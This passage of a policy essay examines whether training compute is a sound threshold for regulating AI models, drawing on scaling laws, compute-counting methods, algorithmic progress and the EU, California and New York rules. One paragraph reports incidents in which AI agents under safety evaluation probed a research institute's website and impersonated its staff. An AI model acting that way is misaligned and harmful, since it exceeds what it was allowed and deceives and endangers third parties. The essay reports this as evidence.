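Stronger evidence came when China automated its monitoring stations, which began sending readings to the central government in real time. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2019), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, studied 654 stations in 123 cities. Reported PM10 rose by 35 micrograms per cubic metre immediately after automation, about a third of the post-automation average. The instruments for measuring PM10 had not changed, and satellites detected no sudden change in the air. Separate analyses of 74 cities found significant under-reporting in 33. The government had recovered much of the index's value by taking control of the readings away from the people it was judging. Better monitoring would not have helped with the French firms, because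 many of them really did stay small.

### Comparing four indices

Date of birth is an almost purely natural index, and training compute is an input that developers choose. Blood alcohol and firm size fall between the two on some properties and outside that range on others.

| | Date of birth | Blood alcohol | Firm size | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the value | Almost nobody | The driver | The employer | The developer |
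| Cost of moving it | Prohibitive without forgery | A taxi fare or a drink forgone | Lost output | Lost capability, unless the developer can make it up |
| Whether the harm moves too | Not applicable | Yes | Seldom | Sometimes |
| Speed of drift | Slow, over decades | Very slow | Moderate | Fast |
| Dependence on an accounting convention | Slight | Slight | Strong | Strong |

People have some control even over a date of birth, since parents can sometimes schedule a caesarean before or after the cut-off date for starting school. Age also depends on a convention for counting it. In the traditional Korean count, a baby is one year old at birth and turns two on the next New Year's Day.

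Blood alcohol complicates any sharp line between natural indices and indices that the regulated can choose. Drivers choose how much to drink, so by the first test it belongs with training compute. Yet it is among the best indices the law has, because the easiest way to lower it is to drink less, which makes the driver safer. Another advantage is that drivers, on Hansen's evidence, cannot aim for a reading just below the limit, whereas Japanese carmakers could hit a target weight almost exactly. A developer who plans a training run in advance has control over compute that is closer to the carmakers' control over weight.

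The relation between an index and the outcome it stands for tends to change faster when the index measures a designed input, such as employees or computing time. These inputs cost money, so companies try to get more out of each unit whether or not anyone regulates it. A company that succeeds can do more with 49 employees than it used to do with 60. Nobody is trying to make teenagers mature more in each year, and the relation between age and health changes much more slowly.

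A counting convention matters more when different ways of counting can put the same party on different sides of the threshold. French labour, commercial, social security and tax law each define firm size slightly differently. Garicano and colleagues saw the clearest drop at 50 employees when they used the tax definition, which averages the headcount on the last day of each quarter. The drop was less clear in a count taken on 31 December and in one that converted part-time jobs into full-time equivalents, although they suspect that the full-time-equivalent result partly reflects how the data files estimate working hours. Measuring training compute requires similar decisions about which operations to include. A convention also gives the regulated party another way to change its measured size, since changing what falls within the count may be easier than changing the thing itself.

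### Does choice make a threshold illegitimate?

One could argue from all this that a designed input can never be a legitimate threshold:

- The regulated party chooses the value of a designed input.
- A party that can choose the value will put it just below the threshold.
- A party that does so is as dangerous as it was before.
- A threshold that dangerous parties can escape in this way is not legitimate.

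The first premise is true by definition, but it proves little. Drivers choose their speed, and hardly anyone thinks this makes speed limits illegitimate. Choice even has an advantage, since people can comply with a limit on something they control. People can't evade a rule by changing a natural index such as age, but for the same reason they can't earn better treatment under it. A rule that treats all 18-year-olds as dangerous drivers gives none of them a reason to drive carefully.

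The second premise holds only for parties that gain more than they lose by moving below the threshold. Plants with 112 tonnes or more accepted the duty, and France has many firms with more than 50 employees. A developer whose business depends on having the most capable model may prefer the legal duties to a smaller training run, especially if the duties are light. The heavier the legal consequence, the more parties will move, so a threshold that works for a duty to notify can fail for a prohibition. Lawmakers can also make moving harder by defining the index so that the easiest evasions no longer work, as China did when it automated its monitors.

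The argument depends mainly on the third premise, which is sometimes true and sometimes false. Suppose each tonne at the plant with 111 tonnes causes an expected loss of £5,000 a year from accidents. If the plant gives up 12 tonnes for good, it spends £48,000 and averts an expected loss of £60,000, so the rule has worked even though the safety programme never applied. If the plant instead moves the 12 tonnes to a sister company's shed across the road, it may spend just as much, but the danger is unchanged and the rule has failed. The plant reports 99 tonnes either way, so a regulator cannot tell from the index which it did and has to find out.

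Success in this sense can still fall short of what the legislature wanted. If the safety programme would have cut the plant's expected losses by a fifth, it would have averted £111,000 a year. By giving up the 12 tonnes instead, the plant saves £2,000, and the public gets £51,000 less protection than the programme would have provided. The public is better off than with no rule, but a lower threshold, or duties that increase gradually with the amount stored, might do better.

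The fourth premise is too strong, because every threshold misses some dangerous cases. If 200 of 1,000 large plants get below the threshold without becoming less dangerous, the duty still applies to the other 800, including the largest. That may be good enough for a reporting duty, but not if the 200 are the most dangerous plants, which could happen if companies with the most to hide try hardest to avoid the duty. A legislature can guard against this by letting officials extend the duty to particular cases below the threshold, as the EU's AI Act does.

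The argument holds only as a warning about indices that a party can easily lower without reducing the harm. A self-reported pollution reading is clearly such an index, but blood alcohol is not. Training compute is one if the developer gets the same capability from fewer operations, but not if the developer accepts a weaker model.

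## How well training compute tracks capability and harm

Defenders of a compute threshold assume that more training compute makes a model more capable, and that a more capable model can do more harm. Researchers can test the first assumption on hundreds of existing models, but the second is much harder to test because most of the large-scale harms that worry legislators have never happened.

If capability is only weakly related to harm, a compute threshold will track harm poorly, even if compute tracks capability closely. When compute is related to harm only through capability, and both relationships are linear, the correlation between compute and harm is the product of the other two correlations. For instance, if compute correlates with capability at 0.9 and capability correlates with harm at 0.5, compute correlates with harm at 0.45. A regulator who replaced compute with a perfect measure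 of capability would raise the correlation with harm only to 0.5.

### What scaling laws predict

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a very large body of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. Loss falls as training compute rises, regularly enough for researchers to write the relationship as a formula:

L(C) = E + AC^(−α)

Here C is training compute, and E is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, because text is partly unpredictable. A and α are constants estimated from experiments. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, fitted curves of this form to small language models, with E at 1.9. If α were 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute would multiply the remaining loss above E by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a cut of about 11%.

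Compute is a cause of this improvement, not just a correlate. Training the same kind of model with more compute lowers its loss if the compute is divided sensibly between a larger model and more data. Meta came close to running this experiment in 2024, when it released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Its methods probably changed little in that time. tmychow used these models in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* to estimate how benchmark scores rise with compute. GPT-4.5, which had about ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4, did at least as well as the estimate implied.

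A scaling law predicts an average over all kinds of text, so a legislator cannot use it to predict which tasks a model will be able to do. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that compute predicts performance averaged over many tasks but is unreliable for any single task. Its co-authors include Heim, whose paper with Koessler defends compute thresholds. In the study's example from school mathematics, models once needed about 34 billion parameters to solve 80% of a standard set of problems. Researchers later raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45% to 68% by using about 2% more compute for specialised training.

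The harms in question depend on particular abilities, such as designing a pathogen or breaking into a power company's computers. A regulator could estimate a model's average performance quite well from its training compute and still be wrong about those abilities.

### Two ways to count

An investigator can estimate training compute from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × rated speed × training time × utilisation

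Utilisation is the share of their rated speed that the chips achieve, typically between 20% and 60%, because they spend much of their time waiting for data. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s. If training took 90 days at 35% utilisation, the total was about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, twice the EU's threshold. Erben and colleagues say that large training runs usually last two to four months. Sixty days at 20% would give 8 × 10^24 operations, and 120 days at 60% would give 5 × 10^25. An outsider who knew only the number of chips could not tell whether GPT-4 exceeded the threshold.

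The other method estimates training compute from the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. When a model processes one token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so N parameters need about 2N operations. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about 4N more, for a total of about 6N per token. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations.

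| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters used for each token (N) | 405 billion | 37 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| 6ND | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Position relative to the EU's 10^25 | Above | Below |

For Llama 3.1 405B, a more detailed calculation that allows for long texts gives 4.06 × 10^25 operations, so the simple formula is about 6% too low. The hardware figures are consistent with this. Meta used 16,384 H100 chips, each rated at nearly 10^15 operations per second, and at 40% utilisation the training would have taken about 67 days.

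DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its 671 billion parameters. Using all 671 billion in the formula would give 6 × 10^25 and place the model well above the threshold. Erben and colleagues correctly count only the active parameters, since the idle ones do no arithmetic. Developers still use this design. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a successor that extends it to the early layers, where V3 used all the parameters.

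Other cases have no obviously right answer. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 10^25 operations each and uses them as the starting point for a single mixture-of-experts model. The total is 10^26 operations. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the ten, because combining them may create little new capability, but they acknowledge that this rule could let a developer hide compute.

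The formula can also miss most of the computation. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, and it used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to search for each move but only about 10^11 to learn from it. Counting only the learning would leave out more than 99% of the total. A hardware count includes the search, but it cannot separate activities that share a chip.

Across 23 models with both estimates, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. That is a small error for a threshold meant to distinguish models that differ tenfold, but it could decide a case near the threshold. For a threshold of 10^25, a developer might get 8.5 × 10^24 from one method and 1.2 × 10^25 from the other. Erben and colleagues recommend taking the geometric mean, which here is 1.01 × 10^25 and slightly exceeds the threshold.

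### A better model below the line

The EU's compute threshold covers Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, but not DeepSeek-V3, released that December. *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, describes DeepSeek-V3 as the best open pretrained model of its time, although it used about a tenth as much compute as Llama 3.

Compute fails Prentice's fourth condition for surrogate endpoints, because knowing who trained a model and when still helps us predict its capability after we know its training compute.

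One pair of models does not refute the general correlation. Erben and colleagues reproduce a chart of 231 language models in which those trained with more compute clearly tend to have lower loss. But the correlation is strong partly because compute varies a hundred-millionfold among these models, so a tenfold difference in efficiency hardly shows. Among models trained with 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, a tenfold difference is half the range on a logarithmic scale. A threshold has to separate models in a narrow band around it, so the correlation over the whole range overstates how useful compute is for this purpose.

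### What the count leaves out

When the EU drafted its rule, pre-training accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute, according to a joint post by Epoch AI and policy writers at Google DeepMind, which has an interest in how the rule develops. Developers have since improved models in several ways that a count of operations measures poorly or not at all.

The most important of these methods is reasoning training, a form of post-training in which a model practises working through problems at length before answering. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was probably based on its earlier GPT-4o. In its strongest setting, o1 scored 77% on a set of difficult science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, and 95% on hard mathematics problems, compared with 50%. Epoch AI thinks the extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Some of the gain came from letting o1 think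 for longer when answering, which doesn't add to training compute.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that reasoning training lets a developer cut pre-training about tenfold and get the same performance. For example, a model that needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of older post-training could be matched with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of reasoning training. OpenAI very likely used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding.

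This may be partly temporary. Post-training used so little compute that developers could multiply it without adding much to the total, and it has been growing about tenfold every three to five months. As it becomes a large part of the total, further increases will show up there. DeepSeek reportedly used about 20% of R1's compute on post-training. But a total that counts every operation equally will still understate the capability of models whose developers used a larger share of compute on the more productive kind of operation.

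Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". An early student, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Distillation saves compute only if someone has already trained the teacher, so it helps developers who are catching up but is of little help to one trying to build the most capable model in the world. A threshold that ignores the teacher's compute is therefore more likely to miss a follower's model than a leader's, which is a serious fault if the legislature wants to regulate every model with a given dangerous capability.

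Developers also train models on synthetic data, which is text written by other models. For Microsoft's phi-4, producing this data took the equivalent of about 25% of the pre-training compute, an unusually high share. The EU's preamble counts this compute. Erben and colleagues would rather exclude the compute used to make data that any developer could reuse, but they acknowledge that the preamble suggests otherwise. They also point out that if a model writes a hundred answers and the developer keeps only the best, it is unclear whether to count the compute for one answer or all hundred. Reward models, which grade another model's answers during training, raise similar questions, since a developer may use a lot of compute to build one that never becomes part of the finished product.

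Finally, a model can become more capable after training ends. Giving it a web browser, a place to run code, or more computation per use improves its results. None of these changes its training compute, so a model released below the threshold stays below it.

### Hooker's critique since 2024

Hooker had made much of this case in 2024. As Erben and colleagues summarize her critique, she argued that the relation between compute and capability was becoming less predictable, with small models often outperforming larger ones. She added that counting training operations ignores data quality and better optimisation. She also objected that neither 10^25 nor the US order's 10^26 had a clear scientific justification, and that the rules did not specify how to count newer techniques.

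Her point about ranking has held up well. DeepSeek-V3 outperformed a model trained with more than eleven times its compute, and OpenAI replaced GPT-4.5 with a better model that took less compute to train. It is less clear that the EU's threshold has missed the leading models, because a threshold can still cover them when compute misranks many of the models above it. If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations and GPT-4.5 about ten times as many, GPT-5 would have had to use less than a twentieth of GPT-4.5's compute to fall below the threshold of 10^25.

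The same figures count against raising the threshold to 10^26, as Erben and colleagues recommend. They argue that 10^25 covers too many models of earlier generations that probably pose no systemic risk. But Epoch AI reports that in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most state-of-the-art models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times its compute. On the middle estimate for GPT-4, that puts them below about 6 × 10^25. A threshold of 10^26 might therefore have covered GPT-4.5 and left out several better models. The estimates are rough, so this may be wrong, but it suggests that by 2025 there was very little room between a threshold that was too low and one that was too high.

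Erben and colleagues reply to Hooker that the Commission can designate a dangerous model even if it falls below the compute threshold. This is a good answer to the worry that such models will escape regulation, but it means officials will have to find them by some means other than compute. As for whether the threshold is arbitrary, Erben and colleagues chose 10^26 mainly because a regulator can examine only so many models, and they would aim for the top 10 to 20. That is a sensible way to use limited staff, but it does not show that models become dangerous at 10^26.

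### How fast the meaning of 10^25 drifts

If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of r each year, a capability that takes 10^25 operations today will take 10^25 / r^t after t years.

Central estimates of r range from about 3 to 60. A 2024 analysis by researchers at Epoch AI put it at about 3 for pre-training, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 64. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a similar guess of about 4 from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. A 2025 analysis by some of the same Epoch researchers gave 6. Anson Ho's 2026 Epoch AI newsletter, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, collects these estimates and settles on about 10 once post-training is included, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets 60 by averaging over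 capability levels with subjective weights, but the median of the same data is 16.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute after three years for a capability that took 10^25 | Time on one A100 at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 10^25 | About 1,000 years |
| 3× | 3.7 × 10^23 | 38 years |
| 6× | 4.6 × 10^22 | 4.7 years |
| 10× | 10^22 | 1 year |
| 60× | 4.6 × 10^19 | 41 hours |

The last row is hard to believe because it implies that within three years a hobbyist with one old chip could reproduce a model that took 10^25 operations to train. A rate of 60 may describe how quickly followers caught up over some short period, but it probably cannot last. Even at the first estimate of threefold a year, a threshold that marks a given capability today is 27 times too high after three years.

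The estimates are so uncertain because researchers often do not know how much compute a model took, and few benchmarks remain useful long enough to compare old models with new ones. Small samples can produce absurd estimates. GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute, which would imply a yearly improvement of 5^12, or about 244 million-fold. Researchers who use larger samples avoid that mistake, but they usually assume that every developer's methods are equally good at any given time. One critic calculated that correcting for this could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine. Developers may also train for the benchmarks, which would exaggerate progress.

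Some of the apparent efficiency gain comes from leaving out part of the compute. If a student model trained on a teacher model's outputs reaches last year's capability with a thirtieth of the compute, the usual method counts this as a thirtyfold improvement, even though the teacher's training made it possible. A legislature that included the teacher's compute in its index would see slower drift. Ho suspects that better data, including synthetic data, accounts for much of the measured progress, though he is not sure the numbers support this.

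### Why there may be no single rate

Earlier work estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find where this gain came from, Gundlach and colleagues removed modern improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together these improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. The researchers estimated from other studies that the remaining improvements reduced it by less than another factor of ten, which leaves most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

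Gundlach and colleagues found a likely explanation when they compared models of different sizes. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, has an advantage over the older LSTM that grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. Extrapolating to the compute of leading models in 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data.

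So the drift depends on how much compute the models use. A factor of 22,000 over 11 years is about 2.5 a year, while the small-scale experiments found a factor of less than 100, or less than 1.6 a year. A regulator who measured progress only on small models could badly underestimate how fast a threshold at 10^25 FLOP was becoming outdated. But the extrapolation to large models is very long. The largest transformer in these experiments had about 29 million parameters, less than a ten-thousandth as many as Llama 3.1 405B, and nobody has checked whether the pattern continues that far.

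Developers with a lot of compute may benefit most from new methods. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* adds that researchers have historically needed large amounts of compute even to develop and validate the biggest advances. Both points make it less likely that someone with very little compute will suddenly overtake the leaders, but followers can still copy a method once a leader has discovered it.

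### Whether the line should fall or rise

If a legislature wants a compute threshold to mark a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, it must lower the threshold as methods improve. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) makes this point about a proposed treaty that would ban training above a certain amount of compute. If developers learn to build a catastrophically dangerous model with less compute, governments have to lower the limit or it will no longer stop developers from building one.

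Alternatively, the legislature might want to identify the most advanced models at any given time. The threshold must then rise, because developers have been increasing compute as well as improving their methods. Erben and colleagues report that the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024.

| | Line for a fixed capability (falls 3× a year) | Line for the largest models (rises 4.5× a year) |
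|---|---|---|
| Start | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| After one year | 3.3 × 10^24 | 4.5 × 10^25 |
| After two years | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^26 |
| After three years | 3.7 × 10^23 | 9.1 × 10^26 |

After three years the two lines differ by a factor of about 2,500. A threshold left at 10^25 covers too few models for the first purpose and too many for the second. Moving it in either direction makes one of these errors worse.

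The AI Act does not clearly choose between these purposes. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which implies a rising threshold. But the risks it lists, such as those to public health, remain after someone builds a stronger model. Erben and colleagues prefer a rising threshold, partly because a falling one would soon cover a huge number of models. Even a fixed threshold covers more models each year. Epoch AI identifies xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first notable model above 10^26, and projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

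Their preference makes sense if new dangers appear first in leading models and the regulator mainly wants early warning. It makes less sense if a danger grows as the capability spreads, because the regulator would stop watching a kind of model just as more people became able to build it.

A compute threshold that rises over time must also keep covering the most capable models. The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, but most of the best models up to 2025 stayed within three times the compute of GPT-4. A regulator who raised the threshold in step with the largest runs would have tracked developers' budgets and missed some of the most capable systems.

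### What outsiders cannot check

Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page gives capability index scores for the leading models of September 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162. There appear to be no public estimates of the training compute for any of the three. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each of the largest developers uses, but developers divide their chips among experiments, training and serving customers.

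Outsiders therefore cannot test the correlation on the models that matter most to the law. In 2025 Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5, because developers could not keep scaling up post-training much longer without increasing total training compute. If that happened, compute may again be a better guide to which model is most capable than it was in the year GPT-5 was released. If not, the case against the threshold is stronger than the public evidence shows.

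The European Commission is better placed to check how well compute tracks capability and harm, because it can demand a developer's compute figures and compare them with its own test results. Publishing even a rough comparison, without naming the models, would help settle the question. Evidence from open models is not an adequate substitute, because their developers may rely more on distillation and have less compute.

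### From capability to harm

The main argument for the second link is that some harms require a capable model. A model that cannot find flaws in software, for example, cannot do much to help someone break into a computer. This is a good reason to watch capable models even without statistics linking capability to harm. But capability is not sufficient for harm, and Erben and colleagues describe the relation between capability and systemic risk as "poorly understood".

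The capability scores are averages over tests, and test results may not match performance on real work. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-scoring models on its index, on real tasks from its own work. Neither met its standard for an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Publications* page. A model that fails that standard may still be dangerous, because an attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once.

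The same page describes incidents in October 2026 in which AI agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff during another organisation's safety evaluation. The agents obtained no private data. The incidents are evidence that current models will sometimes attempt harmful things that nobody at the target expected, which makes the second link, from capability to harm, more plausible. They cannot show how the risk changes with capability, because that would require comparing weaker and stronger models in the same situation.

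Safeguards can affect harm more than capability does. Suppose 100 people try to use each of two models for a serious attack. The stronger model would give each of them a 10% chance of success, but its safeguards stop 95 of them, so the expected number of successful attacks is 0.5. The weaker model would give each of them a 4% chance and has no safeguards, so the expected number is 4. The weaker model is therefore eight times as harmful by this measure, which could not be inferred from its training compute.

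Access affects how many people try to misuse a model and whether its safeguards last. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can monitor users and block them. If it publishes the parameters, anyone can copy them and train the safeguards away. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so someone who has a copy does not need the amount of compute that makes training visible to a regulator. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) reported that the best models with published parameters were about four months behind the best closed ones. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page estimated the gap for cyber capabilities at six to seven months. A dangerous ability in a closed model may therefore appear in a published model, without effective safeguards, within a year.

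Some harms depend mostly on the number of users. ChatGPT probably has close to a billion users a week. If bad medical advice from a chatbot that popular seriously hurt one user in 100,000 each week, it would hurt about 10,000 people a week, even if the model was small and not among the most advanced. For a harm like this, the number of users would be a more direct index than training compute. Compute may still be slightly informative, because a developer that spends heavily on training usually needs many customers to recover the cost.

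The relationship between capability and harm also changes over time. Erben and colleagues point out that a capability can become less dangerous as society adapts, for instance when defenders use AI to find and repair the flaws that attackers would have exploited. Suppose that each year better defences multiply the training compute an attacker's model would need under unchanged methods by d, while better training methods divide the compute needed for any given capability by r. A compute threshold meant to mark a fixed level of danger should then be multiplied by d/r each year. If d is 2 and r is 3, a threshold of 10^25 would fall to about 3 × 10^24 in three years. The threshold would rise if defences improved faster than training methods.

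Estimating d is harder than estimating r because it would require testing how attackers with models of different strengths fare against the same defences. The value of d probably also differs between harms. A software company can repair a flaw within days of learning about it, but people cannot become immune to a new pathogen that quickly.

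## What legal consequences a compute threshold can carry

Lawmakers can still use a weak index as a threshold if exceeding it has only minor legal consequences. Defenders of compute thresholds say that existing laws already work this way. Whether they are right depends on what happens to a developer whose model exceeds the threshold, and the consequences differ a good deal between the European Union and the American states.

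### The EU procedure

The EU uses training compute for more than one purpose. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, training compute above 10^23 operations indicates that a model is general-purpose if the model can generate language or turn text into images or video. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Both figures come from guidelines, which do not bind the courts, and the Commission treats 10^23 as a rule of thumb, since some models above it are not general-purpose and some below it are. The AI Act itself sets the 10^25 threshold, above which a model is presumed to pose systemic risk.

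A provider that wants to rebut the presumption sends its arguments with its notification, but the duties apply while the Commission considers the arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it tells the provider. If it rejects them, the provider has owed the duties since the model crossed the threshold. A cautious company will therefore comply while it argues, and if it wins, it will avoid only the cost of complying after the decision.

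Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a legal commentary, explains that to win, the provider has to show that the model poses no systemic risk, not just that good safeguards keep the risk under control. It can be difficult to prove that unexpected abilities will never emerge.

The provider can more easily argue that its model falls short of the most advanced ones. If a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations scores far below the leaders on every serious test, the provider can show this without proving anything about rare disasters. But the Commission has wide discretion over which models count as the most advanced, so nobody can be sure how far behind a model must be. If the Commission accepted such arguments readily, it would in effect be raising the threshold one model at a time. The Act's drafters probably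 did not intend this, since they allowed rebuttal only "exceptionally".

The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. It considers criteria listed in an annex to the Act, including the quality or size of the training data, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and the number of people who use it. One criterion, market impact, also uses a proxy, since the annex presumes a high impact once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. A provider can later ask the Commission to reconsider a designation.

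The Commission can also change the threshold by a delegated act, a measure that amends details of a law without a full legislative procedure. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* notes that it can use the same power to add benchmarks and other indicators. Under Recital 111, thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk.

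Training compute does not clearly meet that standard, since it is a poor guide to which models near the threshold are more capable, and nobody has shown that it strongly predicts risk. This probably does not make the threshold invalid, because a recital guides the interpretation of a law but does not bind as an article does. The same recital says that benchmarks should supplement compute, so it gives the Commission a reason to add other measures rather than abandon compute.

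### Whether the figure has changed

Regulation 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the EU AI Act but left its compute threshold unchanged. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the regulation applied from 27 July 2026, postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems and banned apps that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The official text of Article 51, consolidated to that date, still sets the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations.

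There is no sign that the Commission has changed the figure since then. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) summarizes a meeting with national governments on 18 November, and the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* covers the experts' meeting five days later. Neither mentions a revision. Officials may be preparing one in private, but a delegated act cannot take effect until the European Parliament and the Council have had three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three months.

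In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but that it had not committed to doing so. He expected tens of models to pass 10^25 within months.

The European Commission's explanation of the threshold supports the critics. In an earlier set of questions and answers, the Commission said that the threshold exists to capture the most advanced models, that a handful of companies were then developing such models, and that updates would ensure that it "continues to single out" the most advanced ones. This describes the rising threshold discussed in the previous section. Tens of models have now crossed the threshold, so it no longer singles out the most advanced. The *General FAQ* says that the Commission "must adjust" the threshold when technological developments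 make this necessary, but the Commission decides when that is.

### The American thresholds

Since President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order, states have passed laws with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Under California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, anyone who trains a model with more operations than that is a frontier developer. The law counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones. The EU counts only floating-point operations, so a developer who found a way to train with integer arithmetic could stay below its threshold of 10^25, although the Commission could still designate the model as posing systemic risk.

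SB 53 has two tiers. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and must tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. A developer that, with its affiliates, has annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, originally combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a test based on the cost of the compute. After negotiations with the governor, legislators replaced the cost test with California's revenue figure. The act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

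| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Test of company size | None | Revenue over $500 million, for the heavier duties | Revenue over $500 million |
| Can the developer rebut? | Yes | No | No |
| Can officials add a model below the line? | Yes | No | No |
| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeated violations |

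A company's revenue is a good guide to whether it can afford the duties, but not to how dangerous its model is. A young company funded by investors might have almost no revenue and a model as capable as anyone's. In the cut-off rule, compute is a rough estimate of the probability of harm, while the revenue test limits C, the cost of burdening a harmless case. The states have kept the heavier duties affordable for the companies that bear them, but have accepted that some dangerous models may belong to companies below the revenue line.

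California also updates its threshold differently from the EU. From 2027, its Department of Technology must advise the legislature each year on whether to change the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. This gives developers more warning than the EU's procedure, although a busy legislature may not act on the advice for years.

### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that regulators face a trade-off between indices that are easy to measure and indices that track risk closely. The first kind gives companies legal certainty about whether a rule applies to them, while the second directs the rule at the right models. They conclude that cruder proxies should trigger cheaper and less definitive requirements than better ones. They would therefore use compute only as a first filter, to select models for closer examination.

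Regulation in other fields uses similar filters. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level, and studies the site in depth only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires an online platform to assess its systemic risks once it has 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Besides being available early and easy for outsiders to check, compute is roughly proportional to cost, so a compute threshold exempts small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, on what they call an optimistic assumption about rental prices. But they report that the number of operations a dollar buys had been doubling about every two years, so a fixed threshold reaches companies with smaller and smaller budgets.

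The argument for a filter has two main premises, that a weak index is acceptable if the consequence is light and reversible, and that the consequences of crossing a compute threshold meet this condition.

### Does a light burden excuse a weak index?

The cut-off rule supports the first premise up to a point, since a lower probability of harm can justify a lighter burden. But a light burden does not address the dangerous models that the filter misses. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a compute threshold flags 16 of them along with 80 harmless ones. Capability tests then catch 75% of the dangerous models they examine and wrongly flag 10% of the harmless ones. If the errors of the two stages are independent, the tests catch 12 dangerous models and wrongly flag 8 harmless ones. Eight dangerous models are missed, 4 by the threshold and 4 by the tests.

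| | Test all 1,000 models | Test only models above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 1,000 | 96 |
| Dangerous models caught | 15 | 12 |
| Harmless models wrongly flagged | 98 | 8 |
| Share of flagged models that are dangerous | 13% | 60% |

The filter avoids 904 tests and 90 false alarms but misses three additional dangerous models. That may be an excellent trade-off, particularly if a regulator has staff for only 100 tests. But making the tests cheaper or the paperwork shorter would not recover the three models, because nobody examines them. The first premise therefore addresses the objection from harmless developers above the threshold, but not the objection that dangerous models below it are missed.

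Regulators need a separate way to find these models, such as whistleblowers, incident reports or the Scientific Panel's alerts. California and New York collect incident reports only from developers that have already crossed the threshold.

### How light the EU's duties are

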